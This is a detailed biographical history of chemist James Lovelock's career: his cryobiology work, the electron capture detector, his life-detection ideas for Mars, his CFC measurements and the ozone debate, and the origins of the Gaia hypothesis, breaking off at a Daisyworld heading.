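# James Lovelock: his scientific career, the Gaia hypothesis and Novacene

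## Medical research and the electron capture detector, 1941–1961

James Lovelock (1919–2022) was a British chemist and inventor who worked independently for most of his later life, paid by clients and holding no permanent post. He is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, the proposal that life and its surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth habitable, which he developed in the 1970s with the American biologist Lynn Margulis. Chemists already knew him for the electron capture detector (ECD), which detects traces of compounds that readily take up free electrons. He used it to make the first wide measurements of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), long-lived industrial gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In his last book, *Novacene* (2019), he welcomed superintelligent machines as humanity's successors. The science writer John Gribbin, in Scientific American's *In Memoriam* (2022),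 described him as primarily an inventor, whose ideas about the environment came from what he had found with his instruments. Those instruments grew out of his twenty years in medical research.

Lovelock came from Brixton, then a poor part of south London, and could not afford university. In 1938 he joined Murray, Bull and Spencer, a firm of consultants that paid for him to study in the evenings at Birkbeck College. The war ended his course at Birkbeck, and he moved to Manchester to study chemistry full-time. A few weeks later his professor, Alexander Todd, accused him of cheating because his answers in a chemical analysis were suspiciously good. According to the Science Museum Group's *Remembering James Lovelock* (2022), Lovelock replied that after his job in London he could do that analysis almost in his sleep.

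He graduated in 1941 and took a post at the National Institute for Medical Research in London, an institute of the Medical Research Council. He resigned in 1961, according to his own *Curriculum Vitae* and Clarke and Dutreuil's (2022) *Introduction* to their edition of his letters with Margulis. Watson and Whitfield (2023), in *A tribute to James Lovelock*, mistakenly have him leaving in the mid-1950s, possibly because he was a visitor at Harvard from 1954 and at Yale from 1958.

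### Infection, burns and frozen hamsters

The institute moved Lovelock from problem to problem. In a recorded interview, *How I invented the electron capture detector*, he called this a long apprenticeship and listed physiology, virology and bacteriology, experimental biology and biochemistry among the divisions he passed through. One early task was to measure what heat does to skin by exposing shaved rabbits to radiation, but he burned his own arm instead. Gribbin writes that after about a week of these burns the pain faded to a feeling of pressure, and the patch of skin stayed numb for the rest of his life.

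Most of Lovelock's early work concerned airborne infection. Droplets from a sneeze dry into particles small enough to stay in the air, and he studied how they spread and how to kill the bacteria in them. He published his first paper in 1942, in the *British Medical Journal*. His doctorate, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine in 1948, dealt with organic acids as air disinfectants. After the war he worked at the Common Cold Research Unit near Salisbury, where scientists infected volunteers housed in isolation huts.

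In the 1950s Lovelock turned to the effects of cold on living tissue and animals. A group at the institute under the physiologist Alan Parkes had found that glycerol helps single cells and small pieces of tissue survive freezing to −79 °C, and wondered how much freezing a whole animal could survive. Radoslav Andjus, a visitor from Belgrade, already knew how to chill a rat until its heart stopped and then revive it. Andjus, Lovelock and their colleague Audrey Smith filmed the next experiments and showed the film at an American symposium in October 1955. The proceedings, the National Academy of Sciences' *The Physiology of Induced Hypothermia* (1956), describe the procedure in detail.

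They shut a golden hamster in a jar packed in ice. As the oxygen ran down and carbon dioxide built up, the hamster could no longer keep warm, and after two hours its deep body temperature had dropped to 18 °C. They then laid the unconscious animal in crushed ice and cold water with only its nose clear. It took its last breath at about 4.5 °C, and its heart stopped at 3 °C. They next put it in a bath of propylene glycol, an antifreeze, at −5 °C. Within ten minutes its temperature reached −0.6 °C, and it stayed close to that for an hour because water gives off heat as it freezes. By then the hamster was so stiff that it could lie across a rack, supported only at the head and tail, with a 100-gram weight on its belly.

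To revive the hamster, they put it between the electrodes of a diathermy machine, which heats tissue from within with a high-frequency electric field, and pumped air into its lungs. Its body temperature rose by one or two degrees a minute. At 10 °C its heart was beating steadily, and soon the hamster was breathing and warming itself by shivering. Eight weeks later it was in good health, though it had lost its ear flaps to frostbite.

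About three quarters of the hamsters froze under this treatment. In the rest, the water stayed liquid below its freezing point, and one of these animals recovered completely from −5.3 °C. Lovelock and Smith found that an hour's freezing often turned 40 to 50 per cent of the body's water to ice in the hamsters that froze. The figure could reach 60 per cent in the brain and 90 per cent in the skin, and animals in this state could still recover fully. However, no hamster frozen for more than 70 minutes lived longer than a few days. Heartbeat and breathing returned temporarily in animals frozen for 170 minutes, but there was no sign of life after three hours. Smith was clear that keeping an animal in suspended animation for longer than a few hours would need far lower temperatures, so the hamster experiments give little support to hopes of storing people.

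According to the reference list in the proceedings, Smith alone wrote the two main papers on cooling and reviving the hamsters, and she and Lovelock wrote a third on the biophysics. Lovelock contributed the physics of the ice and the heating equipment, though obituaries tend to credit him with the experiments themselves.

That equipment gave rise to the story that he invented the microwave oven. He told Prospect magazine, in *James Lovelock* (2000), that he had also warmed his lunch in the device, which cost about £10,000, and had never thought of patenting it. NZ Herald's *Microwave resuscitation* retells a more colourful version he gave at 101, which featured an old Royal Air Force transmitter and a box with a cage of chicken wire and a hamster, frozen solid, inside.

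Records from the time support part of this account. Parkes credited Lovelock with the idea of using microwaves and with the design of the generator, which Lovelock built with a Mr Perkins of the instrument division. It used a magnetron, the valve that produces the waves in a radar set. But the animal in the film was a rat, chilled to about 0 °C without freezing, and the waves reached it through a hole placed over the heart, so that the heart would restart before the limbs warmed up. This was a real advance on Andjus's earlier method of holding a hot spatula against the chest, after which only a fifth of the rats lived more than a day. The apparatus was not much like an oven. The chicken-wire box sounds more like one, and Lovelock may well have cooked in it, but the American company Raytheon had been selling microwave ovens since the late 1940s, and Lovelock never claimed to have had the idea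 of microwave cooking first.

### A detector for very small amounts

Much of the damage that freezing does to a cell is to its membrane, and Lovelock wanted to know which fatty substances the membranes contained. Close to his laboratory, Archer Martin and A. T. James were developing gas chromatography, a technique suited to analysing them. It separates a mixture by carrying it in a gas through a column that holds a liquid. Compounds that dissolve readily in the liquid keep leaving the gas stream and fall behind, while those that hardly dissolve pass straight through, so the compounds emerge at different times. A detector at the far end records a peak as each one passes. The peak's time helps to identify the compound, and the peak's size gives the amount.

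Lovelock's samples were too small for Martin's detector. Martin told him to go and invent a better one.

The detector he eventually produced could measure a substance at parts per trillion, or molecules per million million molecules of air. A cubic centimetre of air holds about 25 million million million molecules, so at one part per trillion it contains about 25 million molecules of the substance. That is enough to detect if the instrument can distinguish them from the rest.

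Lovelock had stumbled on the principle years before. According to *The Saga of the Electron-Capture Detector* (Ettre and Morris, 2007), the Common Cold Unit wanted to know around 1948 whether draughts cause colds, but no existing wind gauge could register the draught in a closed room. Lovelock made one that could, using radium he scraped off the dials of wartime aircraft instruments. The radiation produced a slow drift of charged particles, which even faint air movements disturbed. Cigarette smoke and tiny amounts of halocarbons (carbon compounds that contain chlorine, fluorine or another halogen) also disturbed it. Lovelock did not know why, and nobody was interested.

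Lovelock met the effect again in the mid-1950s, when he copied a detector from the oil company Shell that used radioactive strontium to ionise the gas leaving the column. Shell's chemists had used hydrogen or helium, but the institute considered hydrogen too dangerous and helium too expensive, so Lovelock tried nitrogen, with poor results. He remembered how much the wind gauge had depended on its voltage and turned the detector's voltage down. Samples of supposedly pure substances now gave dozens of huge peaks at the wrong times. Then he injected something dissolved in carbon tetrachloride, a common solvent. The current through the detector fell to zero and stayed there for weeks, and he put the detector on a shelf.

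The device on Lovelock's shelf was an electron capture detector. A radioactive foil in the detector sends fast electrons into the carrier gas, where they knock other electrons off the gas molecules and fill the chamber with slow free electrons and positive ions. A modest voltage between two electrodes collects the free electrons, producing a small, steady current. When a molecule such as carbon tetrachloride enters and captures an electron, it forms a negative ion thousands of times heavier than the electron. This ion moves so slowly that it usually meets a positive ion and neutralises it before either reaches an electrode, which reduces the current. At a high voltage, the electrodes collect the electrons before much capture can happen, which is why the effect appeared only when Lovelock turned the voltage down.

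The usual kinetic model turns this into a formula. Suppose that the foil frees electrons at a constant rate *p*, and that *n* of them are loose in the chamber at any moment. With clean gas they disappear at a rate *k*₀*n*, mostly by recombining with positive ions. A compound at concentration *c* removes more of them, at a rate *kcn*. In a steady state gains equal losses, so *p* = (*k*₀ + *kc*)*n*. The current is proportional to *n*. Writing *I*₀ for the current in clean gas and *I* for the current with the compound present gives

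(*I*₀ − *I*)/*I* = *Kc*, where *K* = *k*/*k*₀.

In an illustrative case, the clean current is 3.0 nanoamperes, and a test gas with 10 parts per trillion of a compound lowers it to 2.7. Then *Kc* = 0.3/2.7, or about 0.111, and *K* is about 0.0111 per part per trillion. If an unknown sample lowers the current to 2.4, *Kc* = 0.6/2.4 = 0.25, and the concentration is 22.5 parts per trillion. Assuming that twice the drop means twice the concentration would give 20. The error is negligible for very small drops and grows quickly for large ones, because molecules of the compound cannot capture electrons that others have already taken. This also explains the ruined weeks. Some carbon tetrachloride, which captures electrons about as readily as anything known, had soaked into a rubber seal, and the slow leak was enough to swamp the detector.

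Only *K* depends on the compound, and it can differ by a factor of a million or more between substances. A chlorine atom can stably hold an extra electron, and in many chlorinated molecules it breaks away with the electron as a chloride ion. Several chlorines on one molecule usually make capture faster still. A plain hydrocarbon cannot stably hold an extra electron, so it hardly changes the current. The detector was therefore close to useless for Lovelock's membrane fats. He needed one that responded to nearly everything, and in 1956 he found it by luck. The stores had run out of nitrogen, so he used argon instead, and ordinary compounds gave large, clean peaks. Radiation leaves argon atoms in a long-lived excited state, and these atoms pass their energy to other molecules and ionise them. Instrument makers took up the argon detector almost at once, though a simpler rival soon replaced it.

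Because of the argon detector, Lovelock went to Yale in 1958 at the invitation of the medical researcher Sandy Lipsky, who was trying to separate fatty acids involved in heart disease. There he returned to the unreliable device he had shelved and, with Lipsky, made it into a working instrument. They submitted their paper in May 1959, and it was published in January 1960. Many accounts, including Clarke and Dutreuil's, date the invention to 1957. Ettre and Morris argue more convincingly that it was gradual, with Lovelock coming across the effect by accident around 1948 and again around 1955, and deliberately designing the detector only in 1959.

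In their 1960 paper, Lovelock and Lipsky recommended using the detector to tell classes of compound apart, by raising the voltage step by step and noting the voltage at which each peak vanished and then turned positive. Oddly, they did not mention the detector's special sensitivity to certain groups of compounds.

### Pesticides and the patent

Other people found the use that made the detector famous, which was measuring pesticide residues. DDT and many other insecticides of the time were chlorinated hydrocarbons, which made them nearly ideal targets. Extracts of soil or animal tissue contain many natural compounds, and the detector's insensitivity to most of them became its chief merit. Shell scientists described its use on pesticide residues at a congress in Montreal in August 1961, and chemists from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration followed in Washington that October. In the summer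 of 1962, one manufacturer's newsletter cover showed a single peak produced by a trillionth of a gram of pesticide. Two years later, another manufacturer's publicity chart showed five pesticides in one earthworm.

Lovelock's detector showed, after the fact, that the American biologist Rachel Carson had been right about how far pesticides travel in *Silent Spring* (1962), her book on what these chemicals were doing to wildlife. Writers often say that the detector made the book possible, and Watson and Whitfield say that measurements of the global spread of DDT in the 1960s laid the groundwork for it, but the dates rule this out. The earliest reports of the detector's use on pesticides came about a year before the book and were about methods of finding residues. Ettre and Morris found that the book's more than 500 references rest on research from the 1950s done by other techniques. *Detecting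 chlorinated hydrocarbon residues* (2012), an article in the history journal *Ambix*, concludes that Carson probably did not know the new instruments existed. The U.S. Geological Survey began its own research on monitoring pesticides in water, with the ECD as one of two methods, only in 1964.

Lovelock made much less from the detector than he might have. His hosts at Yale encouraged him to apply for a patent. By Prospect's account, when the patent was granted in 1963, the US government ruled that it owned the rights because he had done the work at Yale, and he lost about $20 million in royalties. The Independent reported his complaint that he had been swindled. The sum is best treated as a rough estimate, and whether the complaint is fair depends on when one thinks he invented the detector. If he invented it in London in 1957, the Americans took something he had brought with him. Their claim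 looks much stronger if he invented it at Yale in 1958 and 1959, when he was working with Lipsky and an engineer from Bell Telephone Laboratories was improving the circuit. By 2000 Lovelock was philosophical about the loss, telling Prospect that with that much money he would probably have lost the urge to work.

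## Independent work on Mars and CFCs, 1961–1980

Lovelock left the institute for America in 1961, and accounts differ on his main job there. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was a full-time professor of chemistry at Baylor University College of Medicine in Houston until 1964, and collaborated on the side with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. Clarke and Dutreuil write that he gave up his salary in 1961 to become an "independent scientist", as he called himself, and they treat NASA's invitation as the start of that career. *The Secret Affair That Bloomed Gaia Theory*, an extract in Mother Jones from Jonathan Watts's biography *The Many Lives of James Lovelock* (2024), also puts the invitation first. NASA wanted an expert in gas chromatography to analyse the soil and air of other planets, and Lovelock, who loved science fiction, was overjoyed. But a full-time professor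 is not independent in Lovelock's sense, so 1964 is probably the better date for the start of his independence.

From then on he worked in a laboratory at home in Bowerchalke, a village about ten miles south of Stonehenge, and described himself as a general practitioner of science. Shell and the instrument maker Hewlett-Packard were his main private clients, and the chemical company DuPont hired him occasionally. He also worked for NASA and two American centres of atmospheric research. DeSmog's *The Lovelock Papers* (2026) dates the Shell consultancy to about 1963, when he was still at Baylor. In 1965 Victor Rothschild, the chairman of Shell Research, commissioned the reports on burning fossil fuels that led to Lovelock's 1966 note on climate.

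The British security services were also Lovelock's clients, for more than fifty years according to Watts. Clarke and Dutreuil mention that he advised on detecting explosives and on following a person by chemical marks. Both tasks suited his ability to detect a few parts per trillion of the right compound. Highfield, in *With Gaia Abandon*, a review of the biography, quotes Watts's description of him as "almost certainly Britain's longest-serving spy". That description makes his work as a technical adviser sound more glamorous than it was, though Lovelock told The Independent that he very much enjoyed his contact with MI5.

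Lovelock argued that having so many clients kept him independent, because he could drop any who asked for something he thought wrong. Margulis teased him that the independent scientist was a mythical beast like the unicorn, with one known example. Clarke and Dutreuil are sceptical of his claim, pointing out that he advertised his independence partly to answer accusations of conflicts of interest in the 1970s, and that he was never really outside the institutions. He sampled the stratosphere from military aircraft, sailed on research ships, spoke at major conferences and published in *Nature*.

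Lovelock's argument is a good answer to the worry that a single client could ruin him. It is less convincing when one client matters much more than the rest, and Peace News' *Unlocking Lovelock?* quotes his authorised biography as calling Shell the "bedrock" of his independent life. Having many clients also does little to help when one of them has a financial stake in a scientific question, as DuPont later had with CFCs. Independence did let Lovelock follow a hunch without first persuading a committee.

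### Life detection from the air

JPL's biologists planned to look for microbes on Mars much as they would on Earth. One of them, Vance Oyama, was designing a box that would pour a nutrient broth over the soil. Lovelock thought this assumed far too much about what Martian organisms would eat. In August 1965 *Nature* published his alternative, which was based on physics. Living things keep themselves highly ordered by taking in matter or energy and putting out degraded waste, so scientists could look for unusual order, or for chemistry far from equilibrium, without knowing anything about the organisms.

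Lovelock suggested several ways to look for life on Mars, one of which was to analyse the atmosphere. A microphone could pick up patterned sounds. A gas chromatograph could measure how common hydrocarbon chains of different lengths were, because in wool wax every second length is more common, while in hydrocarbons from an industrial process the amounts vary smoothly with length. A lander could also heat one soil sample in Martian air and another in an inert gas to see whether the first one burned.

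In an interview for Web of Stories, Lovelock explained that life on a planet has to use the air as a source of raw materials and a place to put its waste, so it must change the air. On a lifeless planet, the gases settle close to equilibrium, with only sunlight to disturb them. A possible sign of life is therefore chemical disequilibrium, in which the air contains gases that would react with each other and disappear if nothing kept replacing them.

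Hitchcock and Lovelock (1967) worked this out in the planetary science journal *Icarus*, using the Earth as a test case. Oxygen makes up 21 per cent of our air, and methane made up about 1.5 parts per million of it at the time. The two gases react to form water and oxides of carbon. These products practically never turn back into methane in air, because that would take at least four steps and oxygen or ultraviolet light would destroy the intermediate compounds first. Something must therefore keep supplying methane. If the stock of methane *S* stays steady and a molecule lasts τ years on average, the yearly supply must be *S*/τ.

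Hitchcock and Lovelock put the stock of methane in the atmosphere at 3.2 × 10¹⁹ molecules above each square centimetre of ground, or about 4.3 billion tonnes for the whole planet. They estimated that living things supply 2 × 10¹⁸ molecules a year over the same area, or some 270 million tonnes worldwide. Dividing the stock by the yearly supply gives a lifetime of 16 years, so if the supply stopped, only about 0.2 per cent of the methane would remain after a century. Chemists now think the lifetime is nearer nine years, so maintaining the 1967 stock would take about 480 million tonnes a year. Hitchcock and Lovelock put the supply from non-living sources at zero. Reactions between hot water and rock do make some methane, but far too little to maintain the stock.

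Oxygen alone is weaker evidence of life, since it might be left over from life that has died out. Sunlight also makes a little by splitting water vapour high in the atmosphere, and the hydrogen then escapes to space. Hitchcock and Lovelock calculated that even if methane lasted 1,000 years, its oxidation would use up oxygen at least 100 times faster than sunlight produces it. They trusted this argument less because it depends on detailed models of the atmosphere.

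Hitchcock (1965), a progress report to NASA, includes an early draft of the paper in which she and Lovelock argued that the air contains suspiciously little carbon monoxide. Engines, fires and methane produce so much of it that half must disappear within about five months. They knew of no chemical process that was nearly fast enough, so they concluded that living things were removing it. By 1967 they had dropped this argument and thought there was, if anything, slightly too much carbon monoxide. In the early 1970s chemists worked out what removes most of it: the hydroxyl radical, a reactive fragment that sunlight helps to form from water vapour in the lower air. This is a serious weakness of the whole approach, because inferring life from the lack of any other explanation is only as reliable as the chemistry known at the time.

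### Dian Hitchcock's share

Dian Hitchcock, a philosopher and systems analyst at the NASA contractor Hamilton Standard, had the job of checking on JPL's search for life. She got her employer to hire Lovelock as a consultant. In March 1965, five months before his *Nature* paper, she sent NASA a scathing report on the biologists' plans. She accused them of assuming that tests for life on Earth would work anywhere, and recommended a method of sampling the atmosphere that she had "initiated" with Lovelock. The *Nature* paper carried only his name, and she later complained that she had deserved more credit.

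The 1967 paper was largely Hitchcock's work. She told Watts that she hardly let Lovelock put a word in, and Lovelock agreed that it was much more logical than his own. In a December 1966 letter, she wrote that they had made false starts by looking for a single telltale gas, until they saw that the improbable thing was the whole mixture. The draft in her 1965 report attributes the starting thesis to Lovelock alone, but it does so by citing his *Nature* paper, then in press. This is normal practice and doesn't establish who thought of what in conversation. Most likely, Lovelock contributed the physics and the instruments, the two of them together arrived at the idea of using the atmosphere as evidence, and Hitchcock did most of the work to make the argument sound.

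They were also lovers. Lovelock ended the affair in 1967 without explanation, their collaboration soon stopped, and Hamilton Standard dismissed her not long after March 1968. This partly explains why later accounts of his work so often leave her out.

### Mars, then and now

Hitchcock and Lovelock did not conclude in their 1967 paper that Mars was lifeless. Lewis Kaplan of JPL and the French astronomers Pierre and Janine Connes had just reported signs of methane there, which Time covered in *Marsh Gas on Mars* as a possible sign of life. Hitchcock and Lovelock noted that methane would be weak evidence of life if the Martian atmosphere contained little oxygen. Later observations did not confirm the report. The atmosphere is about 95 per cent carbon dioxide, with traces of oxygen and carbon monoxide that form when sunlight splits carbon dioxide, and Lovelock took this as strong evidence that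 the planet has no life.

Measured by the energy the gases could release by reacting with one another, Mars's air is further from equilibrium than Earth's, because of the carbon monoxide and oxygen in Mars's air. The usual summary, that Earth's air is far from equilibrium and Mars's is close to it, therefore needs some care. The important question is whether sunlight and rock can supply the gases as fast as they disappear, as they can on Mars.

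The test also cannot rule out every kind of life. Microbes sealed deep underground might exchange almost nothing with the air, and extinct ones exchange nothing. Hitchcock and Lovelock answered the objection that Martian life might be too sparse to notice. By their estimate, Mars has about 30 times less air than Earth per unit of surface (about 60 times less on current figures), so a much smaller amount of life could have the same effect, and living things tend to multiply until they run short of raw materials. This argument is persuasive for organisms that live in sunlight at the surface, but much less so for slow-growing ones in the rock, which may run out of energy before they run out of raw materials.

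NASA dropped their plan in 1966. When the two Viking landers reached Mars in 1976, they carried three biology experiments and a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer, according to *The Search for Martian Life Begins*, a NASA history. Lovelock and Lipsky had recommended pairing those two instruments to NASA in 1964. In one of the biology experiments, soil given a radioactive nutrient released radioactive gas, as it would if microbes were feeding on the nutrient. But in Oyama's experiment, the soil gave off oxygen as soon as it became damp, which suggested a reactive chemical. The mass spectrometer detected no organic matter that the scientists accepted as Martian. Most of them concluded that nonliving chemistry had produced the results. In 2008 another lander found perchlorate, a salt that destroys organic matter when heated, so some organic matter may have been destroyed when Viking's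 ovens heated the soil.

As of late 2026, nobody has found life on Mars, though the case for ancient life has become more interesting. In 2025, scientists working with the Perseverance rover described a mudstone containing organic carbon and spots of iron minerals that microbes often produce on Earth. Chemistry without life might also have made the minerals, and the sample is still on Mars. That year, the Curiosity team also reported hydrocarbon chains of ten, eleven and twelve carbon atoms. Lovelock wanted to measure this sort of molecule in 1965, but three chain lengths are too few to show the pattern he was looking for.

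The Curiosity rover has measured about 0.4 parts per billion of methane on Mars, but a European orbiter has found none. If the rover's measurement is right, the Martian atmosphere holds roughly 3,800 tonnes of methane. If methane lasts about 300 years there, maintaining that amount would take about 13 tonnes a year, which rocks and water could easily supply. Earth's methane supply is hundreds of millions of tonnes a year.

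The method may be most useful for planets of other stars, which landers cannot reach. In *The Recognition of Alien Biospheres*, Lovelock (1980) imagined a starship captain asking whether any planet in a new system has life, and proposed using a telescope to find out. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths of light, so astronomers can identify gases from a distance. Carl Sagan, who had shared an office with Lovelock at JPL, tested the method on Earth with 1990 data from the Galileo spacecraft. It worked, as the instruments detected oxygen and methane together.

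Lovelock's test would not always have detected life on Earth, because for more than a billion years life left almost no oxygen in the air. Astronomers therefore also look for methane and carbon dioxide with little carbon monoxide. They worry about false alarms too, because some stars can make oxygen build up on a lifeless planet by breaking down its water. Nobody has yet found methane and oxygen together on a planet outside the solar system.

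### CFCs over the Atlantic

Lovelock's CFC survey began with the haze at Bowerchalke. He recalled for Web of Stories that wind from Europe sometimes cut visibility there to a few hundred yards. The haze looked and smelt to him like Los Angeles smog, but friends at the weather service told him it was agricultural. To settle the matter, he wanted to measure a substance in the air that could only have come from people. CFCs suited this purpose because they have no known natural source and his electron capture detector responds to them very strongly. He found more of them in the hazy air.

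In 1970 Lovelock measured CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, in wind that had just crossed the Atlantic to the west of Ireland. He was surprised to find about 60 parts per trillion in such clean air. Lovelock (1971), in *Atmospheric Fluorine Compounds as Indicators of Air Movements*, suggested using such gases to track the movement of air. He then took a detector on the research ship *Shackleton* from Britain towards the Antarctic and back, partly at his own expense, to find out how far the gases had spread. All 50 of his air samples contained CFC-11. Lovelock dated the voyage to 1972, but the Science Museum Group's *James Lovelock’s notebook from the RRS Shackleton voyage* is from 1971, so the voyage probably ran across the two years.

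If the whole atmosphere had held 60 parts per trillion of CFC-11, it would have contained about 1.5 million tonnes of the gas. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air, so that concentration equals 1.1 × 10¹⁰ moles of CFC-11, which weighs 137 grams per mole. The true total was probably somewhat lower, because the air over the southern oceans held less CFC-11 than the air over Ireland. Industry had made about 2 million tonnes by the end of 1971, and some of this was still inside refrigerators and foam. Physics Today (1995) reports that Lovelock demonstrated that roughly all of it was still in the air. This slightly overstates his result, because his figures could not exclude a modest loss. They did exclude a rapid loss, since he would have found about 10 parts per trillion if CFC-11 had lasted only a year.

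In the paper on the voyage, which appeared in *Nature* in 1973, Lovelock wrote that these gases posed "no conceivable hazard". The American chemist Sherwood Rowland wondered what eventually became of them. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, went through the usual ways in which gases leave the lower atmosphere, and none of them applied. CFCs do not dissolve in rain, hydroxyl does not attack them, and visible light passes straight through them. They had to drift up to 25 or 30 kilometres, where harsh ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the surface from ultraviolet:

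Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, and the atom starts the cycle again. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, estimated that one chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules, and named Lovelock's discovery as the starting point of the work.

In a paper published in June 1974, Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs could reach 10 to 30 times their existing level even if production stopped growing. As with methane, the level depends on yearly emissions and how long the gas lasts. If 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 entered the air each year and the gas had a lifetime of 50 years, the stock would level off at 15 million tonnes, ten times what Lovelock had found. Because the gas lasts so long, damage would continue for decades after it was first detected.

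Lovelock thought Rowland was going too far and appealed for a "bit of British caution" (New Statesman, 2012). He testified to a US congressional committee on behalf of DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, that the releases were no imminent danger to the ozone layer. When the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, he called the ban arbitrary overkill. He later explained that by "no conceivable hazard" he had meant no conceivable *toxic* hazard.

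That is a fair defence of the sentence from 1973. Breathing 60 parts per trillion of CFC-11 harms nobody, and Molina and Rowland had not yet published. But it does not apply to his testimony to Congress, which he gave when the mechanism was public. There was some excuse for doubt in 1974, when no one had measured CFCs in the stratosphere, but in 1975 two groups took measurements from balloons and found that CFC-11 decreased with height just as Rowland and Molina had calculated. Lovelock was sceptical of environmental alarms in general and seems to have believed what he told Congress, so there is no need to suppose that DuPont bought his opinion. Still, having many clients did not prevent him from being wrong on a question in which one of them had a great deal at stake.

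Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey found the ozone hole using a Dobson spectrometer at Halley Bay and reported it in 1985, though people sometimes credit Lovelock's detector with the discovery. The spectrometer, a 1920s design, compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly. The October readings had fallen from above 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Lovelock's electron capture detector provided the evidence that CFC-11 was rising, which Farman's team plotted against the loss of ozone. Rowland gives northern CFC-11 levels of about 70 parts per trillion in 1971, 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987.

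The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments ended almost all CFC production. The concentration of CFC-11 peaked at nearly 270 parts per trillion in the early 1990s and is now roughly 210, still more than three times what Lovelock measured over Ireland. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 50 years, so without new releases after the peak it would already have fallen to about 140. But old foam keeps leaking it, and some factories in China were still making it illegally in the 2010s.

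Lovelock kept his standing among chemists despite the dispute. NASA gave him three certificates of recognition for inventions used in planetary exploration, and the Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 1974, the year of Molina and Rowland's paper. He received the Tswett Medal for chromatography in 1975 and the American Chemical Society's chromatography award in 1980.

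## The Gaia hypothesis and its critics, from 1966

Clarke and Dutreuil trace the first written version of the Gaia hypothesis to a note that Lovelock wrote for Shell in 1966. He proposed that the climate and the chemistry of the Earth's surface, air and sea had evolved with life to give it the best conditions for survival, and that feedback from living things actively maintained those conditions. This claim that life controls a planet's air went further than his argument about Mars, which had required only that life changes it.

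The historian Leah Aronowsky, in *Gas Guzzling Gaia* (2021), quotes a 1969 paper in which Lovelock and Charles Giffin argued that if the atmosphere is a biological product, it is reasonable to think that its composition is close to the best one for life. They treated this as a small step, but the conclusion does not follow. Traffic produces the air in a road tunnel without keeping it at a composition that suits drivers. Most of the later argument over Gaia has been about what could justify this inference.

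### A steady climate under a brightening Sun

Lovelock's best evidence was the history of the climate. Carl Sagan told him that the young Sun was 25 to 30 per cent dimmer than it is now, which ought to have left the early Earth frozen. A planet settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. If it has no greenhouse gases, that temperature *T*, in kelvins, follows from

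σ*T*⁴ = *F*(1 − *A*).

Here *F* is the sunlight reaching each square metre, averaged over the whole surface, and *A* is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the surface reflects. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre and has an albedo of about 0.3, which gives 255 K, or −18 °C. Greenhouse gases add about 33 degrees, for an average of about 15 °C. With 30 per cent less sunlight and the same greenhouse effect, the average would be −7 °C. Yet geologists find signs of liquid water through most of the Earth's history, and Lovelock suspected that living things had been regulating the temperature.

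Lovelock named this system Gaia, after the Greek goddess of the Earth, at the suggestion of his neighbour, the novelist William Golding. The name first appeared in print in 1972, in a letter to the journal *Atmospheric Environment*. Lovelock wrote that early in its evolution, life had gained the ability to control the global environment, and that it was still using that ability. He found this hard to explain without circular reasoning, and told the journal's editor that he wished he were a "Professor of Teleology", teleology being the explanation of things by their purposes.

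The fullest early statement of the hypothesis was Lovelock's 1974 paper with Margulis in the journal *Tellus*, "Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere". Homeostasis means keeping conditions within a narrow range by feedback, as a body does with its temperature. Lovelock and Margulis claimed that living things together do this for the Earth's temperature, the composition of its air and the chemistry of its seas, and so keep the planet fit for life. Biologists could fairly easily accept that the regulation was done "by the biosphere", but had trouble with the claim that it was done "for" the biosphere.

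### What Margulis added

Margulis had written to Lovelock in the summer of 1970, on Sagan's advice, to ask about the composition of the atmosphere. In 1967, after fifteen rejections, she had published her theory that the complex cells of animals and plants arose when some microbes came to live inside others. Genetic evidence later confirmed its main parts. Lovelock invited her to sign the 1972 letter, but she declined because she had not worked through the methane argument herself. She always credited him with the idea of Gaia, and Clarke and Dutreuil agree that he was the central figure.

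Lovelock knew bacteria mostly as causes of disease and had no mechanism for his regulating system. Margulis supplied one from her knowledge of how other bacteria live, particularly which ones make or consume methane, ammonia and the other gases whose presence he had found odd.

Margulis also brought the Earth's past into the hypothesis. Lovelock preferred to study the planet as it is now, and the 1974 paper ends with his remark that one learns more about a person by talking to him than from his grandfather's bones. Margulis made him read geochemists such as Heinrich Holland. She was right, because only rocks can show whether anything regulated the climate for billions of years. Rocks also contain evidence that is awkward for the hypothesis, since they show that more than two billion years ago photosynthetic bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life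 of the time.

Lovelock and Margulis never agreed on whether to call the Earth an organism. Lovelock often did, as a metaphor for a planet that regulates itself. Margulis objected that no organism lives entirely on its own waste, whereas life on Earth as a whole recycles its carbon, sulphur and other elements. When *Science* described Gaia in 1992 as the idea that the planet is a single organism, she threatened to sue, and the journal printed her rebuttal. She thought the phrase encouraged cranks. It also exposed Gaia to the objection that natural selection, which explains how organisms came to regulate themselves, can't explain how the Earth did, because the Earth has no parents or offspring for selection to work on.

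### The objection from natural selection

In the early 1980s, two biologists argued that natural selection would not favour organisms for improving the climate. Selection favours traits that help their owners leave more descendants than their rivals, but a better climate benefits the rivals just as much. Ford Doolittle made the argument in a 1981 review of Lovelock's first book on Gaia in *CoEvolution Quarterly*, which Margulis herself had helped to place there, and Richard Dawkins made it in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982).

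If making a cooling gas reduces an alga's growth by 1 per cent in each generation, algae that do not make the gas will catch up with those that do in about 700 generations, even if they start out outnumbered a thousand to one. At one division a day, that takes around two years. Selection could favour a well-regulated planet only if many planets competed and reproduced, and Dawkins pointed out that they do not.

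Lovelock had already raised this problem in a 1973 letter to Margulis, asking what algae in mid-ocean stood to gain by making gases "for the benefit of us and giraffes". He had no answer at the time. The objection refutes the idea that organisms evolved to look after the planet, but regulation could still arise as a side effect of traits that benefit the organisms themselves.

### Daisyworld

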